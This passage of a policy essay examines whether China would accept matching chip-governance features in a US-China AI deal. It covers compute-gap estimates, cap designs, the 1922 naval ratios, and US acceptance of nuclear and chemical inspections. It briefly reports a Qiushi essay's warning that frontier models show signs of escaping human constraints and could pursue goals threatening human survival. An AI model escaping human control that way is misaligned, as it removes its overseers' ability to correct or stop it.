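Access to American attestation reports would be useful in bargaining only if Beijing wanted it. The case for matching obligations usually assumes that it does, and that China won't put governance features on its own chips unless American chips carry them too. As of early December 2026, no Chinese official appears to have said so. Chinese officials have repeatedly asked for an end to American export controls and objected to American tracking features on chips sold to China. The idea that China would participate only if the features matched is an inference from those complaints and from its behaviour in nuclear arms control.

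### Equal treatment and export controls

Beijing's response to the US Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 was typical. The rule requires export licences for advanced chips sent to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because the chips might end up in China. The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called this economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked Washington to return to consultation, as Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In June the ministry had urged the United States to "stop discriminatory measures against China," according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global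 semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). In July Beijing denounced a plan to add three export-control measures to the annual American defence bill, Chow wrote in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

Washington could end discrimination by dropping the rule or by accepting the same rule for itself, as it would under a matching deal. Chinese officials clearly mean that it should drop the rule. Their 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and opposes unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. That is a demand for equal access to the technology, which a government could want without caring much about equal inspection.

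The only official AI talks of the Biden years, in Geneva in May 2024, followed this pattern. According to McGuire, the Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese complained about export controls. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in its summary that its delegation had objected to American restrictions, and added that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The White House said its delegation had raised China's misuse of AI, so the Americans also went beyond shared technical risks.

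Asia Society is less inclined to blame Beijing. It describes the talks as a meeting of generalists, with technical expertise "sorely lacking" on both sides. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. China's came from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, not its arms-control department. This suggests that Beijing treated AI as one more subject in a difficult relationship, which would make chip controls an obvious topic to raise. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) calls the results modest. The most significant was the statement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made six months later.

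Chinese officials also have some reason to be wary of governing AI through chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of American policy, traces how the idea changed. Researchers first discussed computing power as a way to prevent anyone from misusing AI. By 2022 the discussion had turned to China in particular, and that October Washington imposed sweeping export controls. Officials in Beijing will probably remember this history when they read a new American proposal for chip features.

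### China's plans for AI governance

Many of China's statements about AI risk would fit a verification regime. The 2023 initiative encouraged the use of technology to prevent AI risks and supported discussion of an international institution under the United Nations. The government's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in July 2025, called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework." *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such statements by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also quotes Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech in Shanghai. Xi wanted countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control," including technological monitoring and early-warning systems.

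The monitoring in Xi's phrase could mean chips that report their use to a foreign government, but it could just as well mean a Chinese regulator testing Chinese models. MIRI collected these quotations to show that China is willing to coordinate, and they do show that, but they include no offer to let anyone inspect a Chinese data centre.

The most striking statement came in November from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), roughly "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance", appeared under the name Qing Yuan. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website ran the passage again on 27 November. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs,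 2026) reports Sheehan's view that no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language on the subject. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy.

Its recommendations are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan says "individual countries" have eroded trust between the major powers and blocked joint work on military AI and risk assessment by repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. Qing Yuan recommends that governments set safety red lines while respecting each state's right to choose its own form of regulation. Since Qing Yuan considers broad agreement unlikely soon, the proposal is to begin cooperation with low-sensitivity subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

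A matching deal on chips would be nearly the opposite of that last suggestion, because it would start with one of the most sensitive subjects. The essay contains no request about American chips. It mentions that countries don't recognise one another's standards for auditing algorithms, and it calls for more compatible rules. A shared format for attestation reports could count as part of that call for compatibility, though this is a generous reading.

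Chinese scholars differ over where to start. In a January 2026 article for China Daily, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong suggest technical safety standards, which they see as the least that states can agree on whatever their politics. This leaves more room for chip features than *Qiushi*'s list does. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai are more sceptical of the model behind most two-sided proposals. Their 2025 article, *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Overcoming the trap of the nuclear technology analogy"), argues that the comparison overlooks differences between the technologies, and that treating the United States and China like the Cold War superpowers leaves out everybody else. They still want global cooperation on AI safety, but their argument counts against copying a Soviet–American treaty.

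### The H20 summons

The clearest evidence of what Beijing distrusts concerns the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. That month, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips, and Congress was considering the Chip Security Act.

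On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned on its WeChat account that foreign chips and devices might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic ones. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of its H20 chip and hand over supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's reasons, which were that American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips and that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control.

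The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20. It based its case on what American politicians wanted and what American experts thought possible. It was more optimistic about the technology than the American chip industry was.

Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, said a hardware backdoor could allow Nvidia's H20 chips to be shut down remotely, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. News outlets around the world also reported an attack on Nvidia in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, but the China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, found that the newspaper had not printed it. One of the newspaper's commentary editors had posted the piece on WeChat, with a video, in a chatty social media style. The project's director, David Bandurski, reads it as an attempt to make Nvidia squirm,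 not as a statement of the leadership's settled view.

A summons can lead to a formal review, though it is not itself a penalty under Chinese law. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from it. The authorities then applied quieter pressure over the H20. By mid-August 2025 they had sent companies notices discouraging its use, most strongly for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

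Beijing probably had motives other than security. Senior American officials had said publicly that the H20 wasn't an advanced chip and that selling it would slow Huawei's growth. Geopolitechs notes that these remarks made many in China more sceptical of the chip. A government that wants to build up its own chip industry has a reason to discourage foreign chips whether or not it believes the backdoor exists. The same doubt applies to the more powerful H200. In early November 2026 hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't let them into the mainland, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026).

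The distrust also hasn't stopped every sensitive buyer. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes procurement records showing that a university with deep ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October. If China's security services were certain that Washington could switch off Nvidia's chips or listen in through them, they would have stopped this kind of customer first.

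### Whose keys, and whose chips

An American governance feature on a chip sold to China gives control and information only to the United States, so the H20 affair doesn't show that China would reject all governance features.

In a location check on an H20 in Shanghai, a server trusted by the Americans would time the chip's reply. Nvidia made the chip's private key, signs its firmware and publishes the values that a verifier compares it with. If the result looked wrong, Washington could cut off the buyer. China would learn nothing about chips in the United States, and the check would exist only to enforce a restriction that China considers illegitimate.

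With matching features, Huawei would issue the keys for Ascend chips and sign their firmware. An American verifier could check the signed reports but could not use them to change what the chip does. Chinese verifiers would receive the same kind of report from data centres in Virginia, and if Washington stopped supplying them, Beijing could stop too. China would still be sharing sensitive information, but it would receive the same kind in return and keep control of its own hardware.

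China's CSAC standard already requires some security features, including a unique identifier. So Beijing doesn't seem to mind a chip that can identify itself, as long as Chinese authorities control the chip. Beijing even accepts, in principle, that AI may need to be shut down. In a 2023 speech that MIRI quotes, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments," but he did not say who should control the button.

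That question would arise again under a ruleset-based agreement, which could give Washington something close to the remote shutdown that the regulator complained about. Even a verification-based agreement would have a problem with the Nvidia chips already in China, because their keys come from an American company. Beijing might insist on off-chip monitoring for those chips, or on replacing them.

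### China's record in arms control

Chinese diplomats have argued for decades that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals bear a special and primary responsibility for disarmament and should cut first. In 1982 China proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing and making nuclear weapons and halve their arsenals. The other nuclear states would then join in. The first Trump administration wanted China to join three-way talks with Russia. Fu Cong, the head of the foreign ministry's arms-control department, replied in July 2020 that China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. The United States then had nearly 20 times as many warheads as China.

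Chinese officials have also long resisted publishing the size of their nuclear arsenal. They argue that a country with a small force depends partly on secrecy for its survival, and that clear intentions, such as China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, matter more than numbers. The same reasoning could apply to a registry of AI chips, which would reveal how far behind China was and where its computing power was located.

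McGuire adds that leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He also says China has a poor record of keeping its promises. The standard American example is China's transfer of missile technology to Pakistan. Washington imposed sanctions on China over it in 1993, the year after Beijing agreed to follow the guidelines of an international export-control group.

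But China has accepted intrusive inspections under a treaty that applies the same rules to every member. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since hosted hundreds of international inspections, many of them at commercial chemical plants. The convention may be a better precedent for chips than nuclear arms control is, because its inspectors answer to an international body and the sites they visit are mostly civilian.

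Talks with China can also stop for unrelated reasons. In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms-control consultations with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan, after one round the previous November. A similar suspension would be a serious problem for a ruleset that both governments had to renew every three months. If reports were sent automatically, evidence could keep arriving while talks were suspended.

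### Three possible answers to a matching offer

Beijing might accept matching obligations. The best evidence is the series of warnings about loss of control and China's experience of chemical inspections. Chinese leaders would also gain information about American laboratories, and Huawei's existing attestation features would keep the cost down for at least one Chinese maker. Beijing seems most likely to accept light obligations, such as attestation and some exchange of usage reports, with Chinese keys in Chinese chips and a role for the United Nations. It seems much less likely to accept a cap, since China has not offered to limit its developers' computing power in any of its statements about AI risk.

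Beijing might instead demand larger American duties. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms, so Beijing could easily adapt the nuclear argument and say that the country with more computing power should report or cut first. The closest parallel in writing about AI is a People's Daily interview (人民日报, 2026) with Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said that developed countries with advanced technology have a greater duty to prevent a reckless rush to superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an English version under the slogan "Better slow than sorry." Zeng is a prominent adviser and the newspaper chose to print his views, but he doesn't negotiate for the government, and he was talking about responsibility in general, not chips. The evidence that Beijing would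 make this demand is therefore strong in nuclear policy but thin in AI policy.

The remaining possibility is that China refuses until it has caught up. McGuire expects this for any agreement that limits Chinese AI, and it fits both Fu Cong's reply in 2020 and what Chinese companies are doing. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and Tencent's chief AI scientist describes self-improving AI as a straightforward idea. How long China would refuse depends on what counts as catching up. Chinese models have come close to American ones on benchmarks, so the wait may be short if Beijing wants parity in models. Chinese chip production remains far behind, and waiting for parity there could outlast the period in which a deal would be most useful.

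Beijing would probably accept attestation most readily and be most likely to refuse a cap, or to demand that Washington go first. Whatever the duty, Chinese negotiators would almost certainly raise export controls, as they did in Geneva. McGuire, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want Washington to keep those controls out of AI talks. A matching offer that excluded export controls would give Beijing a view into American data centres, which it hasn't asked for, but not the relief from them that it constantly seeks.

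## How equal rules fall on unequal amounts of computing power

Equal rules would affect the two countries unevenly, and how unevenly depends on how much more AI computing power the United States has than China. Estimates of that gap vary widely, mostly because some researchers compare what each country's companies make in a year, while others compare what each country already has.

### How large the gap is

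Annual output shows the widest gap. McGuire's figure of 2% compares China's production in 2026 with the AI computing power of American firms. Epoch AI compares only Huawei and Nvidia. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia to ship 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so in computing power the comparison is 880,000 H100-equivalents to 23 million, or just under 4%. (One H100-equivalent is the peak computing speed of one Nvidia H100.)

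McGuire's lower percentage is plausible because Nvidia isn't the only American chip designer. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. Huawei's output also depends partly on stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

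China has more computing power than its own factories have supplied, because it has also bought and smuggled in foreign chips and rented others abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to China, or 5.5%. These figures appear to count H100-equivalents, not physical chips. They match Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That estimate covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, but leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and those from smaller Chinese designers.

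ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents legally, smuggled in 450,000, made 900,000 and rented just over a million in other countries. The total is about 2.8 million, or 14% of the world's supply, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Only about half of the computing power inside China comes from Chinese chips.

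Smuggling is one of the largest uncertainties in estimating China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI computing power would come from smuggled chips.

Since 2022, about 10% of AI computing power has gone to China, including chips China made itself, and 72% to the United States. This is the newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), which uses customs records to work out where chips ended up. An older estimate that still circulates, 15% for China and about three-quarters for the United States, comes from Epoch AI's May 2025 data on GPU clusters.

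The effect of a cap also depends on its unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measuring Epoch's ownership data in gigawatts. That is twice its share in computing speed, which suggests that Chinese-owned chips use about twice as much electricity for the same work. The same cap in megawatts would allow China only about half as much computing.

The basis for setting quotas could matter as much as the size of any cut. America's quota would be 26 times as large as China's if quotas were based on this year's output from Nvidia and Huawei, but only about seven times as large if they were based on where chips have ended up.

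### Four kinds of cap on the same two countries

Suppose America has 100 units of computing power and China has 6. That is between the roughly 4 units China would have based on annual output and the roughly 7 it would have based on ownership. Counting chips by location would give it 14.

| Rule | America | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal, today | 100 | 6 | 17 to 1 |
| Ceiling of 50 for each country | 50 | Up to 50 | As low as 1 to 1 |
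| Cut of 20% for each country | 80 | 4.8 | 17 to 1 |
| Growth of 20% a year, after three years | 173 | 10.4 | 17 to 1 |
| Growth of 5 units a year, after three years | 115 | 21 | 5.5 to 1 |
| Limit of 5 units per training run | 20 runs at once | 1 run | 20 to 1 |

Under the equal ceiling, America would have to switch off half its chips, while China could increase its own more than eightfold. Washington would almost certainly refuse, because the hyperscalers have already paid for those chips and accepting the ceiling would mean giving up the American lead. Beijing would probably like the principle, which fits its demand for equal rights to develop AI.

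But China would benefit only if it could get enough chips to use its allowance. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own production could provide before 2028 or 2029. Washington has approved licences for over 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, but the chips are recorded as not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If export controls stayed in place, American officials would largely decide how quickly China could approach the ceiling, so Beijing would have another reason to bring up those controls in the talks.

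A higher ceiling would only postpone the problem for Washington. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If both countries' stocks grew at that rate, America's would reach a ceiling of 200 in nine months and China's in almost four years.

The 20% cut preserves the ratio, so it looks safer for Washington. Still, America would give up 20 units, more than three times China's entire stock. China would give up scarce chips and remain just as far behind proportionally. Both countries would also have a reason to build as much as possible before inspectors measured their starting stocks. Cheating by China would matter more, because one hidden unit would add 21% to China's 4.8 units but about 1% to America's 80.

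A cap on growth wouldn't require anyone to switch off a chip. If both countries could expand their computing power by the same percentage, Washington would keep its relative lead, though McGuire would object that it could no longer widen that lead. American companies would probably object to a cap of 20% a year, which is a small fraction of recent growth.

Beijing's answer might depend on which forecast it believed. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies' share of the world's computing power has been falling, and expects that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could drop from almost 4% of Nvidia's to around 1% by 2028. In that case, a frozen ratio might be better for China than an open race. Europe 2031 instead assumes that China's share, measured in gigawatts, will rise to about 15% by 2031. If Beijing expected to catch up, it would have little reason to freeze the ratio.

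Growth by the same number of units in both countries would suit Beijing better. The absolute gap would stay at 94 units, but America's relative advantage would shrink every year. But China would have to add 5 units in the first year, nearly doubling its stock, so it would again need far more production or more imports.

The limit on each training run looks easiest for both governments to accept. America could keep all its chips, and China could train a model as large as any American one. But that run would use five of China's six units, leaving one for running other experiments and serving users, while America would have 95 left.

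China would also struggle to bring those five units together. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation. That is about 7% as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and also about 7% of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Unless Chinese developers could combine many sites, a limit of five units would restrain only Americans.

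A limit of half a unit would be more likely to restrain both. America could then make 200 runs of that size at once and China 12. Beijing would have a guarantee that America couldn't train any model with more computing power than China used for its own best models, and Washington could still run more experiments and serve more users. That is probably the fairest trade of the four, but Washington would lose the main benefit of a lead in hardware, the ability to train models that China can't.

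### The naval ratios of 1922

Governments have accepted openly unequal quotas before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers in a ratio of 5:5:3. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships, and Japan could have 315,000.

Japan's negotiators wanted 70% of the American total but accepted 60%. American codebreakers were reading their telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for less. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, also thought Japan would do worse in a building race against a much richer country. A Chinese official who believed Epoch's forecasts could defend a frozen ratio in the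 same way.

Many Japanese naval officers never accepted that argument. They resented the ratio as a mark of inferior status and thought it left Japan too weak to defend itself. By 1934 their side had won, and Japan demanded a "common upper limit," the naval version of the equal ceiling of 50. The Americans and British refused. That December Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. The ratio was only one cause, since Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and the armed forces had gained power at home, but it made the treaty easier for opponents to attack.

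China's quota would be much harder to defend at home than Japan's was. Japan resented 60%, and a ratio based on the current stocks in the example would give China 6%. Negotiators could make the quota easier to accept by offering something comparable to the promise on fortifications, most obviously looser export controls, or by letting China's share rise on a fixed schedule. They could also avoid a ratio by setting a limit per training run. That limit would be the same for both countries, even though America could do far more under it.

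The naval treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in building them until a second treaty limited them in 1930. A cap on training alone might similarly push both countries to use more computing power to run finished models.

### Who would pay for the features

The costs of attestation and usage reporting also depend on how many chips each country has. Aarne and Petrie's illustration implies a cost of $1,500 a chip. At that rate, fitting security hardware to every chip the two companies make this year would cost about $8.9 billion for Nvidia's chips and $2.3 billion for Huawei's.

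America would pay more in total to fit the hardware, but China would pay over six times as much per unit of computing power because its chips are weaker. The cost per H100-equivalent is about $2,560 for Huawei and $385 for Nvidia. The gap would be smaller if the hardware cost less on cheaper chips. Requiring both countries to fit it to every chip could still slow China's expansion more than America's.

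Refitting older chips would be a larger job in the United States but perhaps a simpler one. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, more than four times the 1.12 million that Epoch estimates for all Chinese companies combined. But five American hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, so regulators could reach most of it through a few companies. In China, officials might have trouble even finding the chips, because many came through a grey market where journalists found in 2024 that some buyers ordered only 200 or 300 at a time.

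Those smuggled chips would also cause a legal problem. Attestation would identify each one, so a foreign verifier with help from Nvidia could probably trace the original buyer. Reselling such chips isn't illegal in China, but exporting them there broke American law. Beijing would probably want an amnesty before it declared them. Washington would have to decide whether knowing where the chips were mattered more than prosecuting the smugglers.

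### What each side would reveal

Outsiders already know roughly how many chips the big American companies own, but not what they do with them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership, but developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between its own AI research, its other products and its cloud customers. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, none would answer. Detailed usage reports could expose this information to Beijing and, if they leaked, to American competitors.

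A simple count would reveal more about China. Cottier and Bye had to estimate the computing power of the Inner Mongolia site largely from the cooling equipment on its roofs, and they put it between 36,000 and 141,000 H100-equivalents. An honest report would replace that range with one number. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites a figure from a Chinese conference that put the national total in June 2025 at 788 exaFLOPS (788 × 10¹⁸ operations a second), equal to roughly 790,000 H100s. China does release totals, but outsiders can't check how many of the chips behind them exist or work.

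China could have embarrassingly few working chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than on paper because their software is less mature, and ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia wouldn't service large clusters of smuggled chips. Broken chips can't sign attestation reports, so they would be missing from the count. American hawks could cite a total below Washington's estimate of China's computing power as evidence that pressure was working, or a higher one as a reason to tighten export controls. Beijing therefore has a good reason to withhold a credible count, which ChinaTalk wants partly so that Washington can judge those controls.

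The type of cap affects how much China would have to reveal. Under a ceiling of 50, a country could in principle use its chips to prove that its national total was below the limit without disclosing the total. A 20% cut would make that secrecy harder, because both sides would need to agree on the starting figure. Beijing might therefore prefer a ceiling, even one it had no hope of reaching soon.

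### Better algorithms weaken every cap

All these caps limit computing power, but developers keep finding ways to do more with it. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 40 units to train today would take 5 in two years.

Negotiators would have to lower the limit to about 0.6 units over those two years to keep the most capable permitted model at the same level. China could then fit nine training runs of that size into its 6 units, and America could fit 160 into its own. America would still have 17 times as much computing power, but China would have more than enough to train a model that both governments had considered too dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that as training such a model takes less computing power, inspectors eventually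 become unable to find hidden sites large enough to break the rules.

The country with more computing power may also improve its algorithms faster. Egan argues that a limit on each run would leave America with a research advantage, because it could run more of the experiments that lead to better methods. But those methods spread to other countries. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance. American research could therefore make the limit less effective for both countries, and Washington might have to ask for a lower one because of its own companies' discoveries.

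## When Washington has accepted inspection of its own industry

A matching deal on chips would bring foreign inspectors, or devices that report to a foreign government, into American companies' buildings. Washington has let international inspectors into civilian nuclear plants and chemical factories, but refused to let them into biological laboratories. Its decisions depended largely on what American companies stood to gain, whether the government could keep inspectors away from secret work, and how much an ordinary visit would reveal.

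### The nuclear safeguards offer

In 1967 diplomats were negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would require countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on their civilian nuclear industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs these safeguards, a system of accounts, seals, cameras and inspections that checks whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Countries that already had nuclear weapons would not have to accept them.

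West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries objected because they feared that inspections would disrupt their plants and expose trade secrets, while their American competitors avoided both problems. An official history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency describes a similar worry about France, which had nuclear weapons and would escape the inspections its neighbours faced. Canada also complained of discrimination. By late 1967 the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty, according to the State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*.

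American officials had been considering an offer to open American plants to inspection since at least March. Fisher's *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, sent to the secretary of state, included a draft memo for President Johnson. The draft suggested that the offer would ease allied fears of industrial espionage and reported that congressional leaders had reacted well. On 2 December Johnson announced that the IAEA could apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance." Britain made a similar offer two days later. The State Department credits the two offers with winning over key industrial countries, and West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the importance of the offers. Canada had already dropped its objection because it knew the offers were coming.

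The Soviet Union refused any safeguards on its own territory. Johnson made his offer anyway because he needed to persuade allies such as West Germany and Japan, not Moscow. The offer therefore matched the obligations of America's commercial competitors but not those of its main military rival.

The exemptions were broad. The United States alone decided which plants were eligible, and could remove one from the list if it became involved in national-security work. It could also move nuclear material from a listed plant to an unlisted one. The State Department's account mentions no resistance from American nuclear companies. The agreement gave them some protection, since the IAEA was to avoid discriminating between similar firms.

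The IAEA inspected few of the eligible plants. The United States and Britain had as many eligible plants as all the countries without nuclear weapons combined, so inspecting them all would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. Australia proposed full inspections only at plants that had advanced designs or were sensitive for international competition. Italy, Japan and West Germany agreed. They mainly wanted to know that their competitors faced the same inconvenience, and inspecting a few well-chosen plants was enough to show that.

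The Senate unanimously consented to the agreement in July 1980, and it took effect that December, 13 years after Johnson's announcement. The United States listed more than 200 plants, from which the IAEA first chose two reactors and a fuel factory. *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that the IAEA had carried out over 700 inspections since 1981, but at only about 20 of roughly 300 eligible facilities. The NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* adds that, as of December 2020, the IAEA had not selected any NRC-licensed plants for inspection since 2010, although four were still sending it reports.

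In 2003 the IAEA inspected four of about 250 eligible American facilities. Such thin coverage was acceptable because the inspectors had no American violation to look for. The treaty allowed the United States to have nuclear weapons, and everyone knew it had them. A limit on AI training would need much better coverage. If one of 250 American data centres was hiding a forbidden training run, Chinese inspectors who visited four at random would have a 1.6% chance of visiting that one.

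### The Additional Protocol

After the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA learned that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium near a building its inspectors had visited for years. The agency's members responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that adopted it had to declare more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines and factories for nuclear components. Inspectors could also ask to enter other buildings at a declared site, sometimes with only two hours' notice.

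Several allies again refused to accept rules that did not apply to the United States. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) includes a statement by Norman Wulf, who led the American negotiators. He recalled that the main opposition to strong rules came from Germany, Japan, Canada, Belgium and Spain. These governments worried about their industries' competitiveness and about persuading their parliaments to accept an agreement that exempted the Americans. President Clinton then committed the United States to every provision, with an exclusion for national security. Wulf thought that without this commitment "there might not have been any protocol at all."

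The American nuclear industry supported the agreement. The Nuclear Energy Institute, whose members included every company operating an American nuclear power plant, told the committee that it expected little extra work. It also argued that American ratification would encourage other countries to join. The Commerce Department had asked for comments in 2002 and received only two.

This calm came partly from how little the United States had to open to inspectors. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, told the committee that the government could use the exclusion "unilaterally and without explanation." The IAEA would have no right to question it. A Pentagon official said the United States could refuse access "anytime, anyplace." American officials also planned to declare only activities they could let inspectors check, so they would not have to turn anyone away.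 According to the Arms Control Association, a State Department official argued that inspections in the United States were still valuable because they served a "political purpose."

The committee approved the agreement by 19 votes to 0 in March 2004, and the full Senate consented later that month. Before ratifying it, the president had to certify that rules for using the exclusion would be ready and that officials would assess how vulnerable sensitive sites were. Ratification took over four more years, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Ratifies Additional Protocol*. The agreement took effect in 2009, more than ten years after Washington signed it.

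Administration officials told the committee that the American commitment had been critical to German and Japanese acceptance. But Russia and China, which are also nuclear powers, adopted much narrower versions, without the additional right of access that the United States had accepted. This precedent is not encouraging for a plan in which Washington puts features on its own chips first and hopes that Beijing will copy them.

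Wulf also warned about the precedents that Washington might set. He thought using the exclusion would do little harm, because no other country had quite the same one. But the rest of the text was the same for everyone, so he thought American officials should always ask whether they would want Iran to interpret it the same way. In a two-sided chip deal, Beijing would probably demand for itself any exclusion that Washington kept.

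### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons under the same rules for all its members. Factories that make certain chemicals must report to an international body in The Hague, which can send inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to almost any site in another member country. Unlike the nuclear inspections, these could expose an American violation. But Congress had already ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, so the ban took away little that Washington wanted to keep.

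Chemical companies had a commercial reason to support the convention. It restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the industry's main lobby, warned that staying out could cost American companies as much as $600 million a year in exports. The industry also wanted to distance itself from chemical weapons, and it had helped negotiators work out how inspections could protect trade secrets. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997.

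Congress then weakened the inspections in the law that put the convention into effect. Under the U.S. Code, the president may refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States." The law also stops inspectors from sending chemical samples abroad for analysis, as the Congressional Research Service (2002) explains. Supporters of the convention hoped to change these clauses in negotiations between the House and Senate, but Congress put the bill into a large spending act in October 1998 without amending it.

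Supporters thought that blocking a challenge inspection would violate a basic premise of the convention. They also feared that other countries would copy the American exemptions, which would make inspections less effective everywhere. The damage is hard to measure because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The ban on exporting samples would be a particularly awkward precedent for chips. Under Harack's proposal for checking secret computing work, the owner of the work would take the data to a neutral data centre. Congress wouldn't let a chemical sample go to a foreign laboratory, so it would probably object at least as strongly to sending a frontier model's training data abroad. A data centre in the United States might satisfy Congress, but China could then insist that its own data stay in China, and each government would depend on a data centre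 in its rival's territory to check the other's computing work.

### The biological weapons protocol

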